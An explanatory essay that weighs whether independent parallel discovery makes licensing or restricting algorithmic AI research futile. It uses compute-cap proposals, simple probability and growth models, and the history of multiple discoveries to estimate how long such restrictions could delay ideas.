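# Does independent parallel discovery make licensing algorithmic AI research futile?

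## The argument that licensing would be futile, and the three replies

What an AI system can do depends on how much computation, or *compute*, goes into it and on how well its algorithms use that compute. Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or in operations per second when they mean hardware. *Algorithmic progress* is any improvement in algorithms that lets a system reach a given capability with less compute.

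Some people who fear what advanced AI could do want governments to restrict research on AI algorithms, for example by requiring a licence. But people have long observed that in science, two or more groups often discover the same thing independently at about the same time. If algorithms follow that pattern, stopping some groups would gain very little, because others would find the same ideas shortly afterwards. This is the futility argument, and its strength depends on how long that delay would be.

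### What an algorithmic idea is

A laboratory might need 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a system to a given standard, such as a pass mark on a programming test. If one of its researchers finds a better way of adjusting the system during training, it might need only 10²⁴. With the same chips, the laboratory could then train an equally good system for a third of the money, or spend its old budget and get a better one.

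Some real ideas have saved more than that. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count that as about two years of ordinary progress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that wants states to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

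Chips are much easier to track. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the manufacturer TSMC makes them, and one company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs to make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty cites these bottlenecks as the reason for controlling hardware first, and describes software as considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

An algorithmic idea needs no factory and may fit on a page. It can reach a second group in two ways. In *diffusion*, it spreads from its finder to others who can use it or build on it, through papers, code, conversation and people who change jobs. In *multiple discovery*, the second group finds it without help. Seizing a shipment of chips keeps those chips from the buyer, but silencing a discoverer stops only one source of diffusion and does nothing about the second group's own search. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two MIRI researchers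 (Barnett and Scher, 2025), still listed as open questions how AI companies could protect their algorithmic secrets and what means of control exist besides compute and security.

### Why anyone proposes restricting research

The case starts from the *compute cap*, a legal limit on how much compute an actor may use or own. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) explains why a cap alone would not last. He imagines a regime in which states forbid training above a certain number of operations and gather all sizeable clusters of chips into data centres that inspectors can watch. Better algorithms undermine this regime in two ways. First, training a dangerous system eventually takes fewer operations than the cap allows, so somebody could do it lawfully in a monitored data centre unless the authorities lowered the cap. Second, the training eventually fits on a cluster too small for anyone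 to monitor. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough for such training.

How fast this happens is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations now and the cap is 10²⁴. The compute it needs would fall below the cap in a little over four years at the low rate and a little over one year at the high rate.

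The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip for AI work, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would have to run for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which their draft prohibits training, and they rely on this being impractical. One idea that cuts the compute needed to a third would let the owner reach the same capability in eight months, and three such ideas would shorten the time to about four weeks.

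Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves open which research. The estimates of how fast algorithms improve come from years without a hardware cap. Researchers with less hardware to experiment on might well progress more slowly, so the same rates can't be assumed under a cap. Even at half the lowest estimated rate, though, algorithmic progress would eventually make a fixed cap ineffective.

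Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects something more abrupt than steady erosion. He expects human-level AI to come from a learning algorithm like that of the human brain. Based on his opinions about what the brain computes, he guesses that training it from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card. If he is right, a compute cap would barely restrict the systems that matter most, and the algorithm would be the main thing left to control. Scher and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough that their draft extends beyond today's machine learning.

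### What a research licence would do

A *research licence* is official permission that somebody must obtain before doing a defined kind of research. A licensing authority could use it to do three things:

- turn some applicants away;
- put conditions on the rest, such as inspections, secure premises or regular reports;
- limit what they publish.

Refusing to license research affects the *research pool*, meaning the people, groups and AI systems that are able to find a given idea and are looking for it. Limits on publication affect diffusion. Licensing conditions can affect both a little, since a researcher who must work in a guarded building and file reports will get less done and talk to fewer people.

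The MIRI draft is the most detailed example here, although it proposes bans and monitoring and does not call them licences. Its Article VIII covers methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs, as well as training spread across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. An international body would classify this research as "Controlled", which states would have to monitor and open to review, or "Banned", which they would have to prevent. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The controlled category is closest to a licence because researchers could continue their work under supervision.

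### The futility argument, step by step

An idea is *ripe* when all the earlier ideas, hardware and data it depends on exist.

1. Once an idea is ripe, many people are in a position to find it.
2. No licence can reach all of them.
3. Those whom the licence does not reach will find the idea soon after the others would have.
4. So the licence delays the idea only a little.
5. So the licence is futile.

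The second premise is hard to deny. Some countries will not sign, some researchers will move, and a few people with ordinary computers may go unnoticed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. The usual evidence for it is that the *rediscovery gap*, the time between the first discovery of an idea and the next independent one, has often been short. If two groups found something within months of each other, losing one of them would have delayed the discovery by only months.

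That inference is weaker than it looks, because the two groups belonged to an intact research community whose members could read one another's work. Removing one group is a much smaller intervention than removing most of the community and denying the remaining researchers access to journals.

People also sometimes take years to invent something that was already possible. Byrnes gives the examples of wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies with extreme profit potential, which would include a better AI algorithm. His examples therefore do not show that slow discovery is common where money is plentiful.

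### Who has made the argument about AI

The fullest statement of this argument comes from Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. In *The future of AI is already written*, Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI), Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that "technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible". They cite the modern aluminium smelting process, which an American and a Frenchman discovered separately in 1886, and the jet engine, which a German and an Englishman first ran within about a month of each other in 1937. They also rely on the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science.

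They offer one piece of evidence about AI itself. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that the compute for a system like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This is thin support for the third premise, because the interval between the hardware becoming available and one company's first success doesn't show how soon a second group would have succeeded without the first. Two years is also not obviously short, since at the low rate of algorithmic progress given above, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in that time.

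Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a related but briefer argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning about AI's dangers. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because powerful systems almost "emerge spontaneously from the right combination of data and raw computation", which is close to the premise about ripeness. He added that if companies in democratic countries stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", which is the premise about reach. Eight months later, he called for the industry to pace frontier development.

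Mechanize's essay is about the automation of work, and Amodei's passage is about slowing down AI as a whole. Neither covers research licences, so the numbered argument above is a reconstruction that applies what they wrote about technology in general to licences.

This argument is often accompanied by a different objection, a doubt that anyone would pass or enforce such a law. Byrnes calls regulating people who play with small experimental models and publish the results "a hell of an ask", so unlikely that he thinks it a waste of time to discuss. He would prefer human-level AI to arrive later, other things being equal, and his doubt does not depend on whether researchers make the same discoveries independently.

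### Preventing and delaying

Matthew Barnett and colleagues write that barriers to a technology "will only delay the inevitable". They allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, so they claim only that nobody can prevent a sufficiently valuable one. Amodei's sentence went further and also ruled out substantial slowing. Evidence for one claim need not support the other.

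Suppose that somebody would discover an idea in 2028 without a licence requirement, but that with one nobody discovers it until 2033. The requirement has delayed the idea, and whatever depends on it, by five years, though it has not prevented the discovery. Anyone who shows that a forbidden technology eventually appeared has shown that prevention failed, but still has to establish how long the ban delayed it.

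In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the basic premise of the Mechanize essay. He rejects "total technological determinism" and thinks that societies can bring some technologies forward relative to others. A defender of licences does not need to win that argument, and would only need to show that the date when a technology arrives can change.

The measure from here on is therefore delay, which is how much later an idea comes into use with a licence in force than it would have without one.

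### The three replies

**A licence shrinks the research pool.** Those who make this reply accept that many people could find a ripe idea and that some will escape the licence, but they dispute the third premise, that those who escape will succeed soon. Fewer people searching should, on average, take longer to find something, and the pool for frontier AI is already small. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. They also say that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If so, a prohibition would keep out many more people than inspectors could catch. Peter Barnett notes that a government would also struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

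The strength of this reply depends on who remains. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. Both estimates are for a halt to all AI development, and a pursuer can catch up by copying as well as by discovery, so neither measures the effect of a research licence. They do make the premise about reach a matter of degree, because a licence that misses some people may still cause a long delay if those people are far behind. Barnett warns that AI systems able to do the research themselves would undermine this reasoning, because they would replace the excluded researchers without any new people.

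**A licence slows diffusion.** This reply disputes the first premise, that an idea becomes ripe for everyone at once. An idea is ripe for a group only when that group has the earlier ideas on which it builds, and groups get many of those from other people's publications. If licensed researchers stop publishing, outsiders must work out the missing steps before the next idea is ripe for them too. These delays can add up. If each of ten ideas depends on the one before, and an outside group needs three months to find each idea it would once have read in a paper, it reaches the tenth two and a half years late.

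Algorithmic methods still spread through publication, so a licence would have something to restrict. Barnett observes that both leading companies and smaller groups still publish methods for training efficiently across scattered computers, which are among the techniques most likely to defeat a compute cap.

The historical cases in the Mechanize essay count against this reply more than against the other two. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years, as the software spread over the internet. Both cases show that existing technology can leak, but they are not evidence that outsiders would have developed it independently.

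**Licensing could delay discoveries even if it prevented none.** Someone can accept the first four lines of the argument, including the fourth, that the delay is small, and still reject the fifth, because a small delay is futile only if nobody can do anything useful with it. Scher and colleagues want the time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and for governments to prepare for misuse and mass unemployment. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. This suggests they would judge a delay on a scale of years, and a few months looks small by comparison.

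Not everyone agrees that the extra time would be beneficial. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil want to hasten full automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and much longer lives. On their view, licensing that slowed research would do more harm than licensing that had no effect.

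## What mathematical models say about a smaller pool and slower sharing

How long a licence delays an idea depends on how many groups are looking for it, how hard it is to find and how freely they share their results. Simple models can calculate the delay from these facts, but the facts have to come from elsewhere. The models also show that the same frequency of multiple discoveries in the past can be consistent with very different delays.

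### Many groups looking for one idea

Imagine 20 groups looking for the same idea. Each has a 5% chance of finding it in any year, however long it has already been looking, and no group's luck affects another's. Call the number of groups N and each group's yearly chance h. Between them the groups find the idea at a rate of Nh, which is 20 × 0.05 = 1 a year. Someone throwing a die waits six throws on average for a six, because the chance on each throw is one in six. By the same reasoning, the average wait for the first discovery is

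wait = 1 / (Nh),

or one year here. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, build their formal model of research from the same part. Their researchers work independently, and each solves a problem after a random time of this kind, at a rate that reflects that person's aptitude for it.

Now suppose that the first group to find the idea keeps quiet and the rest go on looking. There are N − 1 of them, so the average rediscovery gap is

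gap = 1 / ((N − 1)h).

With 19 groups at 5% each, that is 1.05 years, hardly longer than the wait for the first discovery.

A licence that removes a share s of the groups leaves (1 − s)N of them, and the wait rises to 1 / ((1 − s)Nh). Subtracting the original wait gives the delay:

delay = s / ((1 − s)Nh), which is roughly gap × s / (1 − s).

The rough version uses N in place of N − 1. This makes little difference with 20 groups, but with two it gives twice the true answer.

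If the licence removes 80% of the groups, four remain. Together they find the idea at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the average wait is five years instead of one, an average delay of four years. One time in five, one of these four groups would have found the idea first anyway, and the licence causes no delay. The rest of the time, a removed group would have found it first, and the remaining four take five years longer on average.

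For an easier idea, where each group's rate is twelve times higher, the wait is one month. The same licence raises it to five months, a delay of only four months.

In both cases, 20 groups would find the idea repeatedly if they kept looking. A historian who recorded only that several groups had found each idea could not tell the two cases apart. So parallel discoveries are evidence of licensing's futility only if the gaps between them were short.

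Even a carefully documented gap can be misleading, because the first group usually publishes and the others drop the search when they read the result. A second discovery is then recorded only if the second group finished before the news arrived. Suppose that news takes three months to spread in the example with the one-year wait. About one idea in five would have a second discoverer on record, and the average recorded gap would be about six weeks. Anyone who put six weeks into the formula would expect the 80% cut to cause a delay of under six months, when the true delay is four years. This cut-off complicates both surveys that ask scientists how often somebody beat them to a result and the Poisson models that researchers have fitted to lists of multiples.

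### When the idea becomes ripe

In the models so far, the idea can be discovered from the start. In reality, researchers can discover it only once its prerequisites exist, so the discovery date is the date the last prerequisite arrives plus the time researchers then take to find the idea. Licensing can lengthen that search. Whether it can also change the date the search becomes possible depends on which prerequisite arrives last.

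Suppose that a training method is useless until chips have a certain amount of memory, and that such chips arrive in 2030. Licensing research would not change that date, although capping compute might. A search by twenty groups would find the method in 2031 on average, and a search by four would find it in 2035. But if the last prerequisite is another algorithm, and research on that algorithm also requires a licence, licensing delays the start of the search as well as lengthening it.

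Some of that extra delay may not carry over to later ideas. Suppose the earlier algorithm would have appeared in 2027, with the chips still due in 2030, and the licence delays the algorithm by four years, to 2031. The idea that needs both then becomes ripe in 2031 instead of 2030. It is delayed by only one year because the chips would not have been available until 2030 anyway. A licence therefore delays such ideas least where theory is already well ahead of hardware.

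Ideas also seldom become ripe overnight. As chips get cheaper, an experiment that one laboratory could afford comes within reach of hundreds. Suppose that each group's chance of success starts close to zero and doubles every year. Cutting the pool to a fifth then delays the discovery only until each remaining group's chance has grown fivefold, which takes 2.3 years. In this version of the model the average gap is 1.4 years, and the delay is gap × ln(1 / (1 − s)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The difference from the earlier formula is large when a licence removes most of the pool:

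| Share of the pool removed | Delay if each group's chance is constant | Delay if each group's chance grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 gap | 0.7 gaps |
| 80% | 4 gaps | 1.6 gaps |
| 90% | 9 gaps | 2.3 gaps |
| 99% | 99 gaps | 4.6 gaps |

If an idea is quickly getting easier for everybody to find, removing 99% of the searchers delays its discovery by less than five gaps. This is good mathematical support for the futility argument.

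But how much a research licence can delay discovery depends on why the idea is getting easier. A licence can't change this if the cause is cheaper hardware, but if the cause is published results on neighbouring problems, restricting those results makes the idea get easier more slowly. If each group's chance of discovery doubled every two years instead of every year, the remaining fifth of the pool would need 4.6 years to make up for the missing groups, on top of the time lost because every group's chance grew more slowly.

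### A chain of ideas

Now suppose that reaching the goal takes ten steps, each of which depends on the one before. There are again 20 groups, and a group working alone solves one step a year on average.

If all 20 groups share each solution immediately, they are always working on the same step. Together they solve 20 steps a year, so ten steps take 10/20 = 0.5 years.

If nobody shares anything, every group has to solve all ten steps itself, which takes ten years on average. But some groups are luckier than others, and the luckiest one determines how soon anyone finishes. A single group has about a 3.2% chance of finishing within five years (the chance that an event that happens once a year on average happens at least ten times in five years). The chance that none of the 20 groups has finished by then is 0.968 to the 20th power, or about 52%. So there is a roughly even chance that at least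 one group finishes within five years, and the average time for the fastest group is also about five years.

Secrecy has made the work take ten times as long without removing any groups. If all 20 groups shared everything, a licence would have to remove 18 of them to cause the same delay.

| | Everyone shares at once | Nobody shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 groups | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 4 groups | 2.5 years | 7 years |

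Sharing speeds up the work because every group benefits at each step from whichever group gets lucky. When one group solves step three, all 20 start step four the same day. Without sharing, a single group would have to get lucky on all ten steps to finish as quickly. Banerjee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for n equally able researchers and a chain of m steps, each of which would take one researcher working alone one unit of time. Instant sharing reduces the expected time to m/n. Without sharing, the expected time stays roughly proportional to m however many researchers there are, provided that the chain is not very short. If the chain has only one step, sharing makes no difference to the date of the first discovery.

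Slower sharing can matter more than a smaller pool when progress consists of many small steps that each depend on the last. This doesn't apply to a single self-contained trick, because nobody needs earlier results to find it.

The example also separates two possible effects of a licence. Suppose every applicant gets a licence but must keep results secret from unlicensed groups. Sixteen licensed groups share results with one another, as do the four groups outside the licence's reach. The licensed groups finish in seven and a half months instead of six, while the outsiders take two and a half years. The licence therefore gives a two-year delay to someone worried about the outsiders, but only a six-week delay to someone worried about the licensed groups. Leaks would shorten the outsiders' delay, and if every secret reached them within a year, they would finish at most a year after the licensed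 groups.

A licence can only stop sharing that would otherwise have happened, and people have reasons to keep results secret even without one. Banerjee and colleagues model two equally able researchers working on two steps, where the first step is twice as easy as the second. If the reward for publishing the first step is less than a quarter of the reward for the second, each researcher does better by hiding the first solution until both are done. If all the reward comes at the end of the chain, each researcher hides every solution until then. A company that earns money only from its finished AI system is in much the same position. Where companies already keep their methods secret, the starting point is closer to the right-hand column of the table, and a ban on publication would do little to reduce sharing further.

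Assuming a single line of ten steps is also very restrictive, because real problems can often be solved in more than one way. A group that could reach the goal by any of several routes would be delayed less by being shut out of one. Banerjee and colleagues study branching networks of tasks, but every task in them is still necessary. They find that immediate sharing gives the shortest expected time in these networks too, as long as each researcher's speed on a task is that person's ability multiplied by the ease of the task.

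### The duplication exponent

The models so far assume that halving the number of groups searching for the same thing halves the rate of discovery. Growth economists have good reason to doubt this. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many goods. But two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Every multiple discovery is an example of this wasted work, and the more of it a field has, the less it loses when some of its researchers leave.

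Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The usual way to write it down comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who revised an earlier kind of growth model because its predictions about the scale of research did not fit the record of industrialised countries. In the notation used here, his equation is

growth rate of A = θ × I^p ÷ A^β.

A is the level of technology, which for AI could be the efficiency of algorithms. I is the amount of research input, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, θ is a constant, and p is the duplication exponent. If p is 1, half the researchers make half the progress, and if p is 0, the number of researchers makes no difference.

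| p | Rate of progress with half the pool | Rate with a tenth of the pool | Time a tenth of the pool needs for what used to take one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 63% | 1.6 years |
| 0.4 | 76% | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 0.75 | 59% | 18% | 5.6 years |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10 years |

(The last column ignores any change in the difficulty of ideas along the way.)

The futility argument amounts to claiming that p, the exponent relating the pool of researchers to the rate of discovery, is low. If p is 0.2, a government could remove nine researchers in ten and progress would continue at 63% of its old speed. In the first example, removing 80% of the groups raised the wait from one year to five. If p is 0.4, the same cut raises it to only 1.9 years.

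So a great deal depends on p, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research.

The best-measured case in software is chess. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied the development of the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Two of them also wrote the Mechanize essay. They measured progress by how much less computing Stockfish needed to play at a given level, and research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated p at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, which puts it between about 0.24 and 0.55. This is evidence of diminishing returns in a field of algorithms. But because the input is tests, the estimate measures how progress responds to more experiments and is little help in predicting how it responds to more people. The developers may also have tested more when the engine looked promising, and Erdil and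 colleagues found no way to correct for that.

The estimates for four other fields each rest on a single overall rate of progress and use the number of paper authors as the input. The central estimates run from 1.3 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) to 2.1 for programs that solve logical puzzles. A value above 1 would mean that doubling the number of authors more than doubled the rate of progress. These figures deserve little weight. The 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.0. A field that lost half its researchers would keep 82% of its speed if the true value were 0.29, but less than 2% if it were 6.0.

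Lower estimates come mostly from older work on patents and whole economies. Most of those listed in a table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lie between 0.1 and 0.5, though one set reaches 0.85. Erdil and colleagues read a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns. A value of 0.2 is therefore possible for AI, but only if results from industries that work quite differently carry over.

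### Why the exponent is so hard to measure

In most fields, research input and technology have grown together smoothly for decades, so statisticians cannot tell whether extra researchers achieved little because they got in one another's way (a low p) or because the remaining ideas were harder (a high β). The data fix only the ratio p/β. Statisticians could estimate p easily if research input had jumped up and down while everything else stayed the same. Erdil and colleagues show that in the United States, technology and the number of researchers moved so closely together that 67 years of productivity data are worth about three independent observations for separating the two exponents.

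AI research has the same problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's equation to it. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. A p of 0.2 with a β of 0.2 fits that ratio, and so does 0.75 with 0.75. With the first pair, a tenth of the pool would initially work at 63% of the old speed, and with the second at 18%. The ratio matters a good deal for forecasting whether AI progress will accelerate, which is what Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know, but it is nearly useless for predicting what a licence would do in its first years.

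Even a precise estimate of p might not apply to a licence, because almost all the estimates come from research pools that grew. If the people who join a growing field are less able than those already in it, each newcomer adds less than the average researcher, which lowers the estimate of p. Erdil and colleagues raise this worry about the usual measures of research input. In that case, a licence that excluded researchers at random, or excluded the best, would slow progress more than we would predict from the measured p.

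An opposite worry is that the pool also includes the chips used for experiments, so a licence that removed researchers but left their computers in use could have a disappointingly small effect. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a mixture in which each input counts in proportion to the money spent on it. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If that share stays at a third, a licence halves the number of researchers, and those who remain take over all the chips, research effort falls to 79% of its former level. If p is 0.4, progress then continues at 91% of its former speed.

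Trammell adds that the exponent probably varies with the size of the pool. A field can usefully employ only so many researchers at once, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and people have to divide up the work and combine what they find. If a field had more researchers than it could use, a licence could remove the surplus without slowing progress, and only further cuts would slow it down. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so AI research probably had no such surplus before AI systems began to do much of it. He suggests testing this by giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording how much further the larger teams get. He says the value of the parameter he is interested in "has barely been studied".

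### When the remaining pool grows

All of this concerns the rate of progress just after a licence takes effect. Later progress depends on whether the remaining pool can grow.

Suppose a licence removes 90% of researchers once, and the remaining tenth then grows as fast as the whole pool used to. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2025. The remaining researchers would be as numerous as the original pool after 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or 3.3 years at the twofold rate. In Jones's equation, the delay to progress grows to that length and then stops growing. The value of p affects only how quickly the delay builds up.

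This follows from Jones's conclusion that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, not on how large it is. That conclusion weakens the case for a licence that keeps out today's researchers but lets the unlicensed groups recruit freely. If the licence also stopped the remaining pool from growing, the delay would keep widening, because each new idea would be harder to find and there would be no extra researchers to make up for it. An authority that had to choose might therefore do better to control how fast research groups expand than to make one large cut and leave the rest alone.

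Excluded researchers may also join groups that the licence does not reach. Suppose, in the original example, that half of the excluded 80% move abroad and are as productive there as before. The pool then shrinks by 40%, and the wait rises from one year to one year and eight months, a delay of eight months instead of four years.

### Who is left outside the licence

The formulas still hold when some groups are better than others, but s must then be the share of the pool's total ability, and using a head count instead can be badly wrong. For example, if four of the 20 groups are strong, with a rate of 0.2 a year each, and sixteen are weak, with a rate of 0.0125 each, together they still find the idea in one year on average. A licence that excludes the sixteen weak groups removes 80% of the field but delays the discovery by an average of three months, while one that excludes only the four strong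 groups delays it by an average of four years.

The outcome therefore depends on which groups remain free to work. If they are hobbyists with ordinary computers, a licence that covers the few leading companies could cause a long delay even though it misses thousands of people. If they include a well-funded laboratory in a country that has refused to take part, the delay might last only until that laboratory makes the discovery itself. A purely American licence could have this second result if Scher and colleagues are right about how close the nearest Chinese company is.

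A short rediscovery gap shows that at least two groups could find the idea at about that time, but not that one of them would have been beyond the licence's reach. Two laboratories in California that publish the same method a month apart would both need an American licence, and the gap between them does not indicate how long a third group elsewhere would have taken. The historical pairs in the Mechanize essay support the futility argument better, because the two discoverers worked in different countries and a licence in one would have left the other free to continue.

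The models also assume that the groups search independently. In practice, researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they often try the same things. Suppose the 20 groups are split evenly among four schools of thought, each with a success rate of 0.25 a year. The five groups in a school try the same approaches in the same order and would succeed on the same day. A licence that removes sixteen groups but leaves one from every school causes no delay. If the four remaining groups all belong to one school, the average wait rises from one year to four. Before licensing, five groups would always finish together, so multiples would be very common and the gaps extremely short. Those short gaps would not show that licensing is futile, because the second licence would still delay discovery by an average of three years.

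Ideas also differ in difficulty, which biases the evidence in a similar way. If half the ideas in a field take the whole pool a month to find and the other half take ten years, nearly all the recorded multiples will be easy ideas, because a second group rarely finds a hard one before reading about it. Removing 80% of the groups would delay an easy idea by four months and a hard one by forty years. The recorded multiples would therefore be evidence mainly about easy ideas, which a licence affects least.

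AI systems also make it harder to count the searchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes them as an expansion of the effective research workforce, which would raise N even if a licence kept people out. But copies of one system are far from independent. Trammell notes that their biases are currently highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of one system may therefore add much less to the pool than a thousand new researchers with different ideas about where to look.

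## How often discoveries are made more than once

In 1922 two American sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. They called the article "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Lists like theirs usually include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray), and later ones are much longer. Robert Merton collected 264 cases from the years 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton collected 1,434, which took him a decade of searching by hand, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025) in *Is Science Inevitable?*

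A list of repeated discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Scientists have published tens of millions of papers, so the 1,434 cases could be the recorded examples of something common, or rare exceptions.

### Merton's claim about singletons

Most discoveries look like *singletons*, discoveries on record as the work of only one person or group. In 1961, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including apparent singletons (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought somebody else was usually on the way to the same result and stopped when the first paper came out. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up the claim by calling singletons "merely forestalled multiples".

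If that is right, the futility argument is much stronger, because someone else was close to making nearly every discovery. Merton's evidence was mostly indirect. He pointed to scientists' anxiety about being first, which would make little sense if nobody were close behind. Sigmund Freud's biographer wrote that questions of priority bored Freud, but Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, reports that he and Elinor Barber had found more than 150 occasions on which Freud took an interest in them. Merton also cited Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries independently.

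Scientists' fear of being beaten to a discovery is weak evidence of how often it happens. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that scientists overestimate how much being beaten harms them. Most beaten teams published anyway and received about 20% fewer citations than the winners. Scientists may also overestimate how likely they are to be beaten. Cavendish is a better example, but he is only one case, and the only part of it relevant to delay is how many years others took to catch up.

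People who cite Merton on inevitability tend to leave out a condition he attached to his claim. He wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If their number falls far enough, he warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was arguing against funding agencies that hoped to save money by paying only one team per problem. A licence would reduce the number of teams in much the same way, so his warning is also the first reply to the Mechanize essay, which relies on his work from some sixty years earlier.

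He similarly thought that others would eventually rediscover what a scientific genius had found, but that it would take a considerable number of them. If so, excluding a few exceptional researchers could set a field back far out of proportion to their number.

### Discovery as a game of chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered an explanation of multiples that needs no inevitability at all. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and takes hold of one apple at random. Some hands will meet on the same apple, and some apples will hang untouched. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often independent chance events coincide, gives these numbers:

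| People holding the same apple | Number of apples |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

Price thought the proportions of pairs, triples and larger groups in Merton's list looked much like this. Simonton later fitted the same kind of distribution to longer lists.

A historian can use the Poisson model to estimate the number of missed ideas, shown in the table's first row, from a list of multiples, even though the list contains no missed ideas. If m is the average number of finders per idea, triples are m/3 times as common as pairs, and singletons are m times as common as missed ideas. So if a list has three pairs for every triple, m is 1, and people missed about as many ideas as they found exactly once.

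In this model, many discoveries can be made more than once while many others are missed. If a licence removes 80% of the pickers, m falls from 1 to 0.2, and the share of apples that somebody picks falls from 63% to 18%. The model doesn't specify when discoveries happen, so it can't be used to estimate the delay in years, but about seven in ten of the discoveries otherwise made in the period it covers would no longer happen in that period.

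The estimate of missed ideas is fragile, however. If the tree had another 1,000 apples that nobody could reach, the record of pairs and triples would be the same, but the untouched share would be 68% instead of 37%. The Poisson fit is also doubtful. Li and colleagues compared Merton's list, Simonton's list and two modern collections with the Poisson distribution, and all four had a long tail, with more discoveries made by many finders than chance alone would produce.

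One would expect a long tail if some ideas attract far more searchers than others. The effect of a licence would then vary greatly between ideas. Where m is 5, the chance that somebody finds the idea is 99%, and an 80% cut in m reduces it to 63%. Where m is 0.1, the same cut reduces the chance from about 10% to 2%.

### What counts as the same discovery, made independently

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that simple chance models, such as Price's with its blindfolded pickers, leave out communication between scientists. They preferred a version of the distribution in which each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely, as would happen if scientists heard about the first and moved on to something else.

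Other critics doubted the lists themselves. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discovery, recalls that scholars attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what made two ideas the same. One standard example of a multiple is the conservation of energy. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that its supposed discoverers had produced different elements of a theory that somebody put together afterwards. If he was right, removing one discoverer might have delayed the whole theory, since the others had not found that person's element.

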